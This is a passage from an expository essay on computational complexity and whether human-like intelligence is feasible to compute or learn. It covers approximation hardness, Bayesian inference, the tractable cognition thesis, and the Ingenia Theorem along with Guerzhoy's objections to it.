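| Planning, partly visible, limited steps | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Planning, partly visible, unlimited steps | Reaching a given expected reward, if possible | Undecidable | Leike and Hutter |
| Chess on an n-by-n board | Knowing whether a player can force a win | EXPTIME-complete | Fraenkel and Lichtenstein |
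| Go on an n-by-n board, Japanese rules | Knowing whether a player can force a win | EXPTIME-complete | Robson |

Such results imply little about a board of fixed size. Robson proved that checkers too is EXPTIME-complete on n-by-n boards, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved the ordinary 8-by-8 game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Nobody has solved ordinary chess, though programs can beat every human without playing perfectly.

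### What this implies for building minds

These theorems hold for every kind of computer. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains the widely accepted principle that any two reasonable types of machine, including neural networks, differ in speed by at most a polynomial. Quantum computers may be an exception, but nobody knows how to use them to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either, and they can't compute anything that ordinary computers can't. If brains are computers of some kind, they face the same limits.

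People don't reach these ideals. They misjudge probabilities, make poor plans and lose at chess. Squark remarks that humans are general intelligences even though presumably nothing in our brains solves NP-complete problems on demand. If the intractability of optimal reasoning ruled out intelligent machines, it would rule out intelligent humans too. The hardness of optimal intelligence is therefore no evidence that a human-level mind can't be built.

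The same mistake is possible in ethics. Stenseke examines what the main moral theories would require of a machine, including working out the consequences of its actions, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument is persuasive, but it also rules out perfect moral people, so it gives us no reason to think that a machine must behave worse than a person.

### Is this the right ideal?

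AIXI may also be the wrong definition of perfect intelligence, since no physical thing could come close to it. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, intelligence is for coping with limits, and an agent with unlimited computing power would not need it.

Legg and Hutter reply that putting resource limits into the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they affect every agent anyway, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

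The rat is a good argument for judging agents by what they achieve. But an ideal should also give designers something to aim for, and on this point Wang's side has the better case. The best agent that fits in a skull would probably differ from AIXI in more than speed, because it would rely on heuristics and on built-in assumptions about its surroundings, which AIXI does without. Leike and Hutter partly accept this, saying that an ideal is useless for guiding research unless a computation can at least approach it in the limit. That is still a weak requirement, because the computation may need longer than the universe will last to get close.

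Other critics object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a related difficulty. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

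None of this supports the view that intelligent machines are infeasible. Even if AIXI is the right ideal, humans fall far short of it and are still intelligent. If it is the wrong ideal, its uncomputability is not a fact about intelligence.

### Fodor's worry about relevance

Jerry Fodor's argument is harder to dismiss because it starts from something people do all the time, which is working out what a piece of news affects. Suppose you hear on the radio that a bridge is closed. The news affects your journey to work, and perhaps tonight's dinner, since one of the guests lives across the river, but not what you believe about the boiling point of water. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argues that almost any belief can be relevant to any other, and that whether a conclusion is reasonable may depend on everything a person believes.

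Checking everything a person believes is infeasible. Two facts may matter only in combination, and even 100 beliefs, far fewer than a person has, form about 10³⁰ combinations. Checking only the relevant ones would help, but deciding which are relevant is the original problem. Fodor did not doubt that people can think, but he concluded that this kind of thinking cannot be computation as cognitive scientists usually understand it, in which symbols are handled step by step without regard to the rest of what a person believes.

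The argument shows that finding every relevant fact is intractable, but people miss some relevant facts. They sometimes remember the guest across the river only when the guest doesn't arrive. To conclude that human-level thinking is intractable, Fodor would have to show that people reliably solve the problem in its general form, and their everyday oversights suggest that they don't. He is still right that we need to explain how people often think of the guest in time without going through everything they know.

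## Is good-enough intelligence easier to compute?

Minds only approximate perfect reasoning, which explains how people can be intelligent without solving NP-hard problems. People often make this point when they hear that perfect reasoning is intractable, but accepting approximate answers doesn't always remove the difficulty. A nearly perfect answer is easy to find for some NP-hard problems, while for others it is NP-hard to find even a very bad one.

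### What a guarantee can promise

In the knapsack problem, a thief wants to fill a bag that holds a limited weight with the most valuable selection of items. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim showed in 1975 how to get as close to it as we like in polynomial time. Suppose there are 100 items, each of which would fit in the bag on its own, and the most valuable is worth €1,000,000. We round every value down to a multiple of €100. A computer then goes through the items one by one, keeping a table of the lightest way to reach each possible total value. The table has at most a million entries, so this takes about 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second. Rounding lowers each item's value by less than €100, and so lowers the value of any selection by less than €10,000. The best selection is worth at least €1,000,000, so the thief loses less than 1%. For an error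 below 0.1%, we round to multiples of €10, and the work takes ten times as long.

The travelling salesman problem is almost as easy to approximate as knapsack when the cities are points on a flat map and the salesman travels in straight lines. In 1998 Sanjeev Arora published a method that finds a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest in polynomial time. It divides the map into four squares, and keeps dividing each square into four until none contains more than one city. It considers only tours that cross the sides of the squares at a few evenly spaced points. This leaves so few possibilities in each small square that a computer can try them all, then combine the results four squares at a time until it has covered the map. Arora proved that if the grid is placed at random, the detours to the crossing points usually add little to the length. As the permitted error shrinks, the running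 time grows exponentially, which is faster than it grows for knapsack.

If the distances can be any numbers, the same problem has no useful approximation. Imagine n towns, some of which have direct roads between them. It is NP-complete to decide whether a round trip on these roads can visit every town exactly once. We can turn this into a travelling salesman problem by setting the distance between two towns to 1 km if they have a direct road and 1,000n km if they don't. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour is n km long. If it doesn't, every tour is longer than 1,000n km. An algorithm that always found a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest could therefore tell the two cases apart. The same argument works with a million in place of 1,000.

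MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible, and theorists know exactly where it becomes hard. Suppose each clause has three different variables, and we set each variable by tossing a coin. A clause fails only if all three of its options are false, which happens one time in eight, so on average the coin tosses satisfy 7/8 of the clauses. A computer can guarantee at least that fraction without randomness by setting the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, so this simple method gives the best possible guarantee unless P = NP. Even if some setting satisfies every clause, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 88% of them.

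Maximum clique, the problem of finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network, is even harder to approximate. In a network of n people, choosing any one person gives a group at most n times smaller than the largest. Håstad and later David Zuckerman showed that guaranteeing a much better factor than n is NP-hard. The theorem concerns how the problem scales as networks grow, not any particular network. As an illustration, in a network of a million people, one of the gaps it covers would be between having a group of 100,000 mutual friends and having none larger than ten.

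Until recently, theorists had proved such exact limits for only some problems. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of rules, each linking two variables so that the value of either determines the other. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find, because we can guess one value and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that if only 99% of the rules can be satisfied at once, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1%, provided each variable has enough possible values. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) therefore describes a problem that can be extremely hard even for someone who will settle for a poor approximation.

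*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the theorem has consequences for many other optimisation problems. A standard tool called semidefinite programming gives approximate solutions to these problems, and the theorem shows that doing even slightly better is NP-hard. One example is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on different teams. Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed in 1995 how to separate at least 87.8% as many rival pairs as the best division does, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

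School exam timetables are hard even to approximate. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) describes a proof that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students published in September 2026 about colouring networks so that linked points get different colours. Exam timetabling is the same kind of problem, because two exams that share a student need different time slots. The proof implies that even if three slots are enough for a school, it is NP-hard to find a timetable that uses at most 100, or any other fixed number.

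### Approximate reasoning

Many cognitive scientists describe seeing, understanding speech and making decisions as Bayesian inference, which combines evidence with prior knowledge to work out what is probably true. Exact inference is NP-hard, so they often add that the brain approximates it. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference can be NP-hard too.

How hard it is to approximate a probability depends on how we measure the error. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* distinguishes absolute error from relative error. An absolute error of 0.1 means that if the true probability is 0.3, the answer lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A relative error is a proportion of the true probability. The difference matters for rare events. If the true probability is one in a million, an answer of zero is very close in absolute terms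 but far off in relative terms. Guaranteeing any bound on the relative error is NP-hard, because the answer would reveal whether a probability is exactly zero, which is enough to solve SAT.

Keeping the absolute error small is easy when there is no evidence to take into account. To estimate how common coughs are, a computer can simulate 20,000 people by following the network from causes to effects, and count how many have a cough. The result is almost always within one percentage point of the truth, however large the network.

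Dagum and Luby's theorem shows that once there is evidence, it is NP-hard to guarantee any absolute error below 0.5. Someone who always answers "fifty-fifty" is never off by more than 0.5, so if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than that.

We can see why from the network for the three-clause formula in the previous section, where coin tosses set a, b and c, and the last item is true when every clause holds. Suppose we know that the last item is true and want the probability that a is true. Five settings satisfy the formula and a is true in two of them, so the exact answer is 2/5. We can still use an estimate that may be off by almost 0.5 to choose a value for a. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability can't be zero, so some satisfying setting has a true. If it is 0.5 or below, the true probability can't be 1, so some satisfying setting has a false. We fix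 a at that value and do the same for b and c. For a formula with n variables, n such estimates are enough to find a satisfying setting if there is one.

The theorem holds even when there is only one piece of evidence and no item depends directly on more than three others. Huggins notes that if a randomised algorithm could approximate these probabilities reliably, randomised algorithms could also solve every problem in NP quickly, which theorists don't believe. Simulation fails when the evidence is rare, because the computer has to throw away every simulated case that doesn't match it. If one person in five has the symptom, the computer can still use about 4,000 of its 20,000 cases. If the evidence is that a formula with 100 variables came out true, and only one setting of the variables makes it true, the computer needs about 10³⁰ simulations to get one usable case.

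In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) trace the hardness to probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They also give a fast randomised algorithm for networks in which causes change probabilities only by a limited factor, for example if bronchitis makes a cough ten times as likely. Huggins calls this condition very natural and concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard. Kwisthout adds that there must also be few pieces of evidence, because with many the problem is NP-hard again, however small the factor. The condition may also be less natural than Huggins suggests. People reason all the time with near-certainties, such as that a lamp without electricity gives no light or that a person in Paris is not in Rome, and they usually have a lot of evidence.

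In 2011, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij took the argument to cognitive scientists in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. Their main example is finding the most probable explanation for a set of clues, such as the most likely account of who did what in a burglary. This is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, or one whose probability is above a fixed level, even 1%. They conclude that claims that the brain can efficiently approximate such tasks are mathematically unfounded.

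Approximate inference programs can give good answers quickly, which seems to contradict this. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that such programs do well only on some of the inputs the theory covers, those for which the task is tractable. The programs' success therefore depends on the inputs, and a theory that doesn't specify which inputs it covers hasn't explained how the mind copes. The researchers allow that brains may use quick and dirty methods, but argue that this isn't enough to make a theory tractable.

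Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that an appeal to heuristics has the same weakness. If a task is intractable, any fast heuristic must get some instances wrong, so a scientist who says that people perform the task by using the heuristic is describing a different task. They propose revising the theory of what the task is.

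### The tractable cognition thesis

These arguments rest on the principle that computational tractability constrains what human minds can do, which van Rooij (2008) examines in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*. People see, talk and plan with finite brains and limited time, so a theory that gives them an intractable task is either wrong or missing a restriction. The thesis takes human abilities as given and uses complexity to test theories about them, so it can't show that a human-like mind is infeasible.

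The missing restriction is often on the inputs. *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) calls a theory without that restriction an overgeneralisation, because it describes people correctly in the situations they can handle but also covers situations they can't.

van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, give the example of an animal that must choose an order in which to visit feeding sites, so that the food it collects is worth at least the effort of travelling. Without restrictions this is as hard as the travelling salesman problem, and they call the theory underconstrained. One remedy is to suppose that the animal handles at most five sites, which it can visit in only 120 orders. Another is to suppose that food is plentiful. If no journey costs more than c, a round trip through n sites has n + 1 legs and costs at most (n +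 1)c. If every site has food worth at least c + c/n, the total is also at least (n + 1)c. Any order will then do, so the animal doesn't need to plan. The two remedies lead to different predictions, since under the first the animal should do badly with more than five sites, and under the second it should do badly when food is scarce.

A restriction can also make a task easy without making it smaller. Suppose you hear a muffled announcement of 100 words, and each word could be one of two similar-sounding ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible readings, and you want the most probable. If how well a word fits depends only on its sound and on the word before it, you can work from left to right and keep only two readings, the most probable one so far that ends in each candidate for the current word. Each new word requires four comparisons, so the whole announcement takes about 400.

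If each word depends on the previous w words, the listener has to remember the best reading for every combination of the last w, and the work rises to about 2ʷ⁺¹ × 100 steps. That is 1,600 steps for w = 3, but for w = 50 it takes seven years at a billion steps a second. The number w is the network's treewidth, which roughly measures how many items one has to keep in mind at once. Kwisthout and colleagues give bounded treewidth as an example of a restriction that makes finding the best explanation tractable, and the listener still gets an exact answer rather than an approximation.

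Problems like this are called fixed-parameter tractable. The time needed to solve them may grow exponentially, or faster, with some parameter κ, but it grows only as a fixed power of the input's size n, so large inputs are manageable when κ is small. This requirement is stricter than polynomial time for every fixed κ, which a method that takes n^κ steps would also satisfy. When n is 1,000 and κ is 10, that method needs 10³⁰ steps, whereas one that takes 2^κ × n steps needs about a million.

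van Rooij thinks that the usual version of the thesis, which requires every mental task to be solvable in polynomial time, is too restrictive. In a talk announced on the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* (2014) page, van Rooij proposed requiring fixed-parameter tractability instead, for parameters that are small in real life. This is a better criterion, because the announcement would fail the older test as a general problem even though people understand announcements. But it leaves a good deal to judgement. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) warns against simply equating fixed-parameter tractable with efficiently solvable, since the definition allows the time to grow with κ in any computable way, though for most known algorithms the growth is reasonable. And someone has to measure whether the parameter really is small in the situations people face. Otherwise theorists can rescue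 any theory by choosing a convenient parameter.

### How people and programs get round hardness

The travelling salesman problem provides impressive evidence that NP-hard problems can be manageable. In 2005 and 2006 a team used the Concorde program to find the shortest tour of 85,900 points, a problem from the design of a computer chip at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. That record stood for a long time, but the university's table of *3D Star TSPs* now includes an optimal tour of 119,614 stars.

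In 2025 the same group found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which would take 178 days. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's estimate that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That estimate is based on checking every tour. The number of possible tours of the bars is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, and the team found the shortest without checking each one.

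The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives the timings for a tour of bars that was found with a heuristic and then proved to be the shortest possible by a second method. Within an hour, Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the heuristic, had a tour that was 0.09% longer than the shortest. The next day he had one that turned out to be the shortest. Proving this took three months and about 44 years of processor time. Almost all the effort therefore went into the proof, which someone who only wants a short route between the bars doesn't need.

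The proof relaxes the rules by letting the salesman split himself between roads, sending half of himself down one and half down another. A computer can find the shortest such plan quickly, and since every real tour also obeys the relaxed rules, no tour can be shorter than this plan. Adding rules that every real tour satisfies raises this lower bound. If the bound reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is optimal. Otherwise, the gap between them is the most by which the tour could exceed the optimal length.

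In October 2025, Yuichi Nagata found the best known tour of 1,904,711 populated places around the world, which is about 7.5 million kilometres long. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports that it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour. For 1.33 billion stars, the gap is at most 0.38%, according to the university's *1,331,906,450 Stars*. The Waterloo group calculates these limits after finding a tour, whereas Arora's theorem guarantees in advance that his method will do well on every flat map. A limit for one tour is often all a user needs, but it doesn't tell us how well the methods will work on the next map. The tour of the bars took 44 processor-years, while a tour of 49,687 British pubs, a much smaller problem, had taken 250. The team had changed their methods in between, and they wonder whether they were simply lucky with the bars.

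Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions that SAT solvers can likewise handle planning problems that turn into formulas with millions of clauses and variables. A modern solver guesses the value of a variable and follows the implications. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

Researchers don't fully understand why this works so well. One idea is that many practical formulas have a backdoor, a small set of variables that, once set, leave a formula that is easy to solve. If the backdoor has 20 variables, a solver needs to try only about a million settings, even if the formula has a million variables. The size of the backdoor is then the small parameter. But Guerzhoy points out in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive* that there is still no formal understanding of what makes a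 good SAT solver, partly because solvers suit some distributions of inputs and not others.

A solver that does well on the formulas engineers write can still fail on one that looks trivial to us. For example, if 101 pigeons have to fit into 100 holes, at least two must share one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the kind of reasoning standard solvers use, the number of steps needed to prove this grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

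Average-case behaviour can be just as different from the worst case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair in a network of a million people are friends. The largest group of mutual friends then has about 33 members. A simple method starts with anybody and keeps adding people who are friends with everyone chosen so far. Each addition rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so the method finds a group of around 20, more than half the maximum. Yet in the worst case, clique, the problem of finding the largest such group, has almost no useful approximation. Real friendships don't resemble the networks in the hardness proofs, though they may not resemble coin tosses either.

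Randomness inside an algorithm differs from randomness in its inputs. It makes simulation possible, and Gwern adds that if a randomised method sometimes errs, we can often run it repeatedly until an error is less likely than a hardware fault. But Kwisthout notes that theorists expect randomised algorithms to solve no more problems in polynomial time than deterministic ones. Randomness alone therefore probably can't make an NP-hard problem tractable.

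Game programs work without guarantees. Perfect play in chess and Go is intractable on n-by-n boards, but Gwern observes that machines have still beaten top human players at both games. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Nobody knows how far such programs are from perfect play, but to win they only have to choose better moves than their opponents in the positions that come up.

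The positions that come up in a game depend on the opponent. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into a type of position that it misjudged, and people could learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo was still superhuman against players who didn't know the method. Human minds are also good enough for ordinary life but fall for optical illusions and confidence tricks.

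A mind can be good enough in many ways, and the theorems about approximation exclude only some of them. A sceptic who cites Dagum and Luby has to show that minds must meet their guarantee on networks as awkward as the ones in their proof. Those who reply that minds merely approximate have to say in what sense and on which inputs. Kwisthout (2015) considers it crucial to settle what it means for an algorithm to approximate a problem. It could mean coming within 1% of the best answer, being right in most cases, or just beating the competition, and each of these can be easy on some inputs and infeasible on others.

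## Has it been proved that a human-like mind cannot feasibly be learned from data?

Engineers now rarely try to write intelligent programs by hand. They choose a general form for the program, usually a large neural network, and let a training procedure adjust it until it fits a great many examples. Learning from data is therefore the version of the finding problem that matters most in practice. The Ingenia Theorem of 2024 proves, on a standard assumption, that no fast method can learn everything that small, fast programs can do, which theorists already had good reasons to believe. The theorem is supposed to show that nobody can make a human-like mind by learning from data in a realistic amount of time, but it doesn't establish that human behaviour is one of the things that fast methods can't learn.

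### Why learning can be hard

A neural network consists of units called nodes. In the oldest kind, each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Training means finding weights and thresholds that give the right outputs on a list of examples. Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n inputs and only three nodes, two that read the inputs and one that combines their outputs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds fits all the examples.

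The proof, which Zarifis (2022) also presents in *Lecture 19 Complexity I*, starts from set splitting, an NP-complete problem. Suppose a firm has n employees and a list of committees, and wants to divide the employees between London and Paris so that no committee has all its members in one city. We can turn this into a training problem in which each example is a row of n zeros and ones that marks a group of employees. The correct output is 1 for every committee and for the empty group, and 0 for each employee alone. A few extra examples force the combining node to output 1 only when both of the other nodes do.

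If a suitable division exists, one node can reject each Londoner and the other each Parisian. The London node has a threshold of −½, and gives every Londoner a weight of −1 and everyone else a weight of n. A Londoner alone scores −1 and fails. The empty group scores 0 and passes. Every committee has a member outside London, whose weight of n outweighs all the −1s, so the committees pass too. Conversely, suppose some weights fit all the examples. We send everyone the first node rejects to London, and everyone else to Paris. Since the empty group passes, each node's threshold is below zero. If a node rejects several people one by one, their combined score is no higher than their separate scores, so it also rejects them as a group. Since every committee must pass, none can be entirely in one city.

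This theorem is about fitting every example perfectly with a very small network. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, by Kearns and Valiant, argues that some tasks would remain infeasible to learn even with a bigger network or a few errors allowed. It develops Valiant's earlier observation about secure ciphers, using public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key decrypt it. A learner can make its own training data by encrypting random bits and pairing each encrypted message with its bit. A short, fast program that contains the key gets every example right, but any method that learned from the examples to predict the bit even slightly more than half the time would break the encryption. Kearns and Valiant showed that a fast method for learning logical formulae from examples would break several well-known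 ciphers, whatever form its answers took. If those ciphers are secure, which nobody has proved, some tasks that are easy to perform are infeasible to learn.

Parity functions show that the difficulty of learning can also depend on the method. For example, a lamp might have 100 switches and be on when an odd number of those in a hidden group are up, while the other switches do nothing. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, but a learner who suspects this kind of rule can find the right one quickly, because each observation gives a linear equation and about 100 different equations determine the group.

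Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. This hardly works for the lamp. If the switches are set at random, any two different groups predict the same lamp state exactly half the time. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 switches in the hidden group is therefore no more accurate than one that includes none of them, so the average error doesn't fall as the guess gets closer. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that no fast method can learn parities if it uses only averages over many examples.

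### Why training works on real data

Learning succeeds only when a learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the data. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and we have seen its value for seven of them. Exactly two rules fit what we have seen, and they disagree about the eighth string. If all rules are equally likely, no learner can predict the eighth value better than chance. This is a simple case of the no free lunch theorems.

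In photographs, for example, a cat looks much the same in the left half of the picture as in the right, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Convolutional networks build in both facts by looking for small patterns and using the same detector everywhere in the picture. A detector for a pattern of 10 by 10 pixels needs 100 weights. Without these assumptions, a layer with one detector for each of the 50,000 pixels in a small grey picture would need a weight for every pixel in each detector, or 2.5 billion weights in total.

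In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 categories. The network's top five guesses included the right category for about 85% of new photographs, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses. Their network had far more than three nodes, so a great many settings of its weights could give good results, and they didn't need to find the best one.

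Blum and Rivest had similarly concluded from their theorem that engineers should look for a suitable network and a suitable way of encoding the inputs. The right encoding can make even parity easy to learn. Suppose each observation of the lamp comes with a running tally that records, after each switch, whether the count so far is odd or even. The learner then only has to find out which switches change the tally, and it can do that one switch at a time.

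Theorists can explain only some of this success, and nobody can prove in advance that gradient descent will learn a new kind of data. But the hardness theorems don't imply that it will fail.

### The Ingenia Theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to make a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia's conditions are far better than any real engineer's. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The researchers also grant that thinking is a kind of computation, so some program does produce human behaviour.

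Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a human might do in it. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D. We write B for the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s for the smaller set of behaviours that humans might display in situation s. There is also a limit K on the length of the program, which represents the computer memory that Ingenia can afford. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

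Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, so ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat random choice. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability at least δ(n).

Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny but must be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, it is enough for one attempt in a million to produce a program that beats random choice by one part in a million. On yes/no questions with one human answer each, that program would be right 50.0001% of the time.

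The theorem holds even if every program that Ingenia considers runs in polynomial time. So it is about the difficulty of finding the right program, and it would apply even to a mind that took little computation to run.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We can draw as many examples (x, y) as we like, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. We also get a size limit k, and a promise that one of these descriptions is true:

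- **Perfect:** some fast program M of at most k bits always predicts y correctly, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- **Chance:** every program M of at most k bits, fast or slow, has Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n). If n is 10,000 and δ is ½, then in the chance case the best program beats a coin toss by at most 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one part in 10³⁰. The problem is to decide which description is true.

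Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are almost as far apart as they could be. This follows from a theorem about learning programs of limited size that Hirahara proved in 2022. Hirahara's reduction uses random numbers, so ruling out a fast method requires assuming not only that P ≠ NP but also that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it to solve any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance:

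1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the only human response to it. The possible behaviours are 0 and 1, so random choice is right half the time.
2. Set K equal to k, give the method some examples and let it produce a program.
3. Test this program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that score is clearly above one half, and "chance" otherwise.

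In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding one that beats chance. If δ(n) is 1/n², the probability that 10n² runs all fail is about 0.005%. In the chance case no program within the size limit is noticeably better than a coin toss, so nothing the method produces can pass the test. Testing is also feasible. If the margin ε(n) is one percentage point, a few hundred thousand fresh examples are enough to tell 51% from 50% reliably.

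The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast randomised algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, and therefore for every problem in NP. If no such algorithm exists, AI-by-Learning cannot be solved quickly either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

### What its authors conclude

They argue that any AI system engineers make in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity of a mind, such as language or reasoning. They say building the capacities separately wouldn't help, because anyone who could quickly build the parts and quickly join them would have a fast method for building the whole. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human in casual tests but not in careful ones, and say these systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve.

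A program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. There are 2ⁿ situations of n bits, so if n is 1,000, a program that errs in one situation in a million is wrong in about 2⁹⁸⁰ of them.

The researchers also make a narrower argument against the claim by some AI companies that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if there is a fast procedure that provably finds what it is looking for. They are right that nobody has such a proof for human-level AI, but a search can still succeed without one, as SAT solvers often do.

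### Is the theorem about human behaviour?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) makes the main objection, which is that the letter D stands for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. Ingenia's method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and these have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on everything else would be no use in step 2, so its existence wouldn't contradict anything. The reply appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026 under a slightly different title.

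The theorem establishes that every fast learning method fails on some source of examples, but the paper's abstract claims that they all fail on one particular source, humans. Guerzhoy compares this to declaring a particular SAT formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether it is a 2-SAT formula.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no fact about human beings. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout leaves the mathematics unchanged and seems to prove that nobody can train a network to classify ImageNet, yet Krizhevsky and colleagues trained one in 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations get larger. This reply is awkward for the defender because human beings can't take in situations of unlimited size either. It also doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's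 other example, learning to separate bright pictures from dark ones, where a picture is bright if its average pixel is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. That task is easy for pictures of any size, but the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

The distributions that make Hirahara's problem hard are very unlike human behaviour. In the perfect case, the correct program computes a parity of the bits of x, as the lamp does with its switches.

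With around 100n examples, a learner that solves equations will almost certainly find a parity that is right on at least 99% of new examples. Writing that parity down takes one bit for each of the n positions in x, plus a short piece of code that is the same for every parity. If the size limit K is larger than that, Ingenia can solve these cases easily. They can be hard only if K limits the program to about the length of a single situation's description, or less.

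Real AI systems are nowhere near that limit. One version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights, which take up about 1.1 trillion bits. The longest text it accepts is about 2.2 million bits, so the program is roughly half a million times as long as its largest situation. The result of Kearns and Valiant is a better starting point for showing that learning is infeasible for programs of that size, because a generous size limit doesn't help anyone break a cipher. The examples would then be encrypted messages, and the argument would also depend on the security of the cipher.

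### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and allows that a better proof might exist. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, since nobody can reduce a hard problem to an undefined one. Human behaviour is also highly structured. People mostly produce grammatical sentences and, when they play chess, legal moves. The proof would have to show that what remains after accounting for all such regularities is still hard to learn.

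One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow algorithms whose results are infeasible to predict. For example, a person can encrypt a message by hand. If the key is secret, no learner can predict the result from other people's messages, so part of human behaviour is unlearnable in the strict sense. Guerzhoy replies that our working memory is small and we do such calculations on paper. If the training data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier, as it does for the lamp with a running tally. If the data leave the steps out, the learning problem is artificial, because removing the right parts can make any data unlearnable.

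Another, simpler answer is that a human-like machine would have to be able to encrypt a message with its own key, which is easy. It wouldn't have to guess someone else's key, since people can't do that either.

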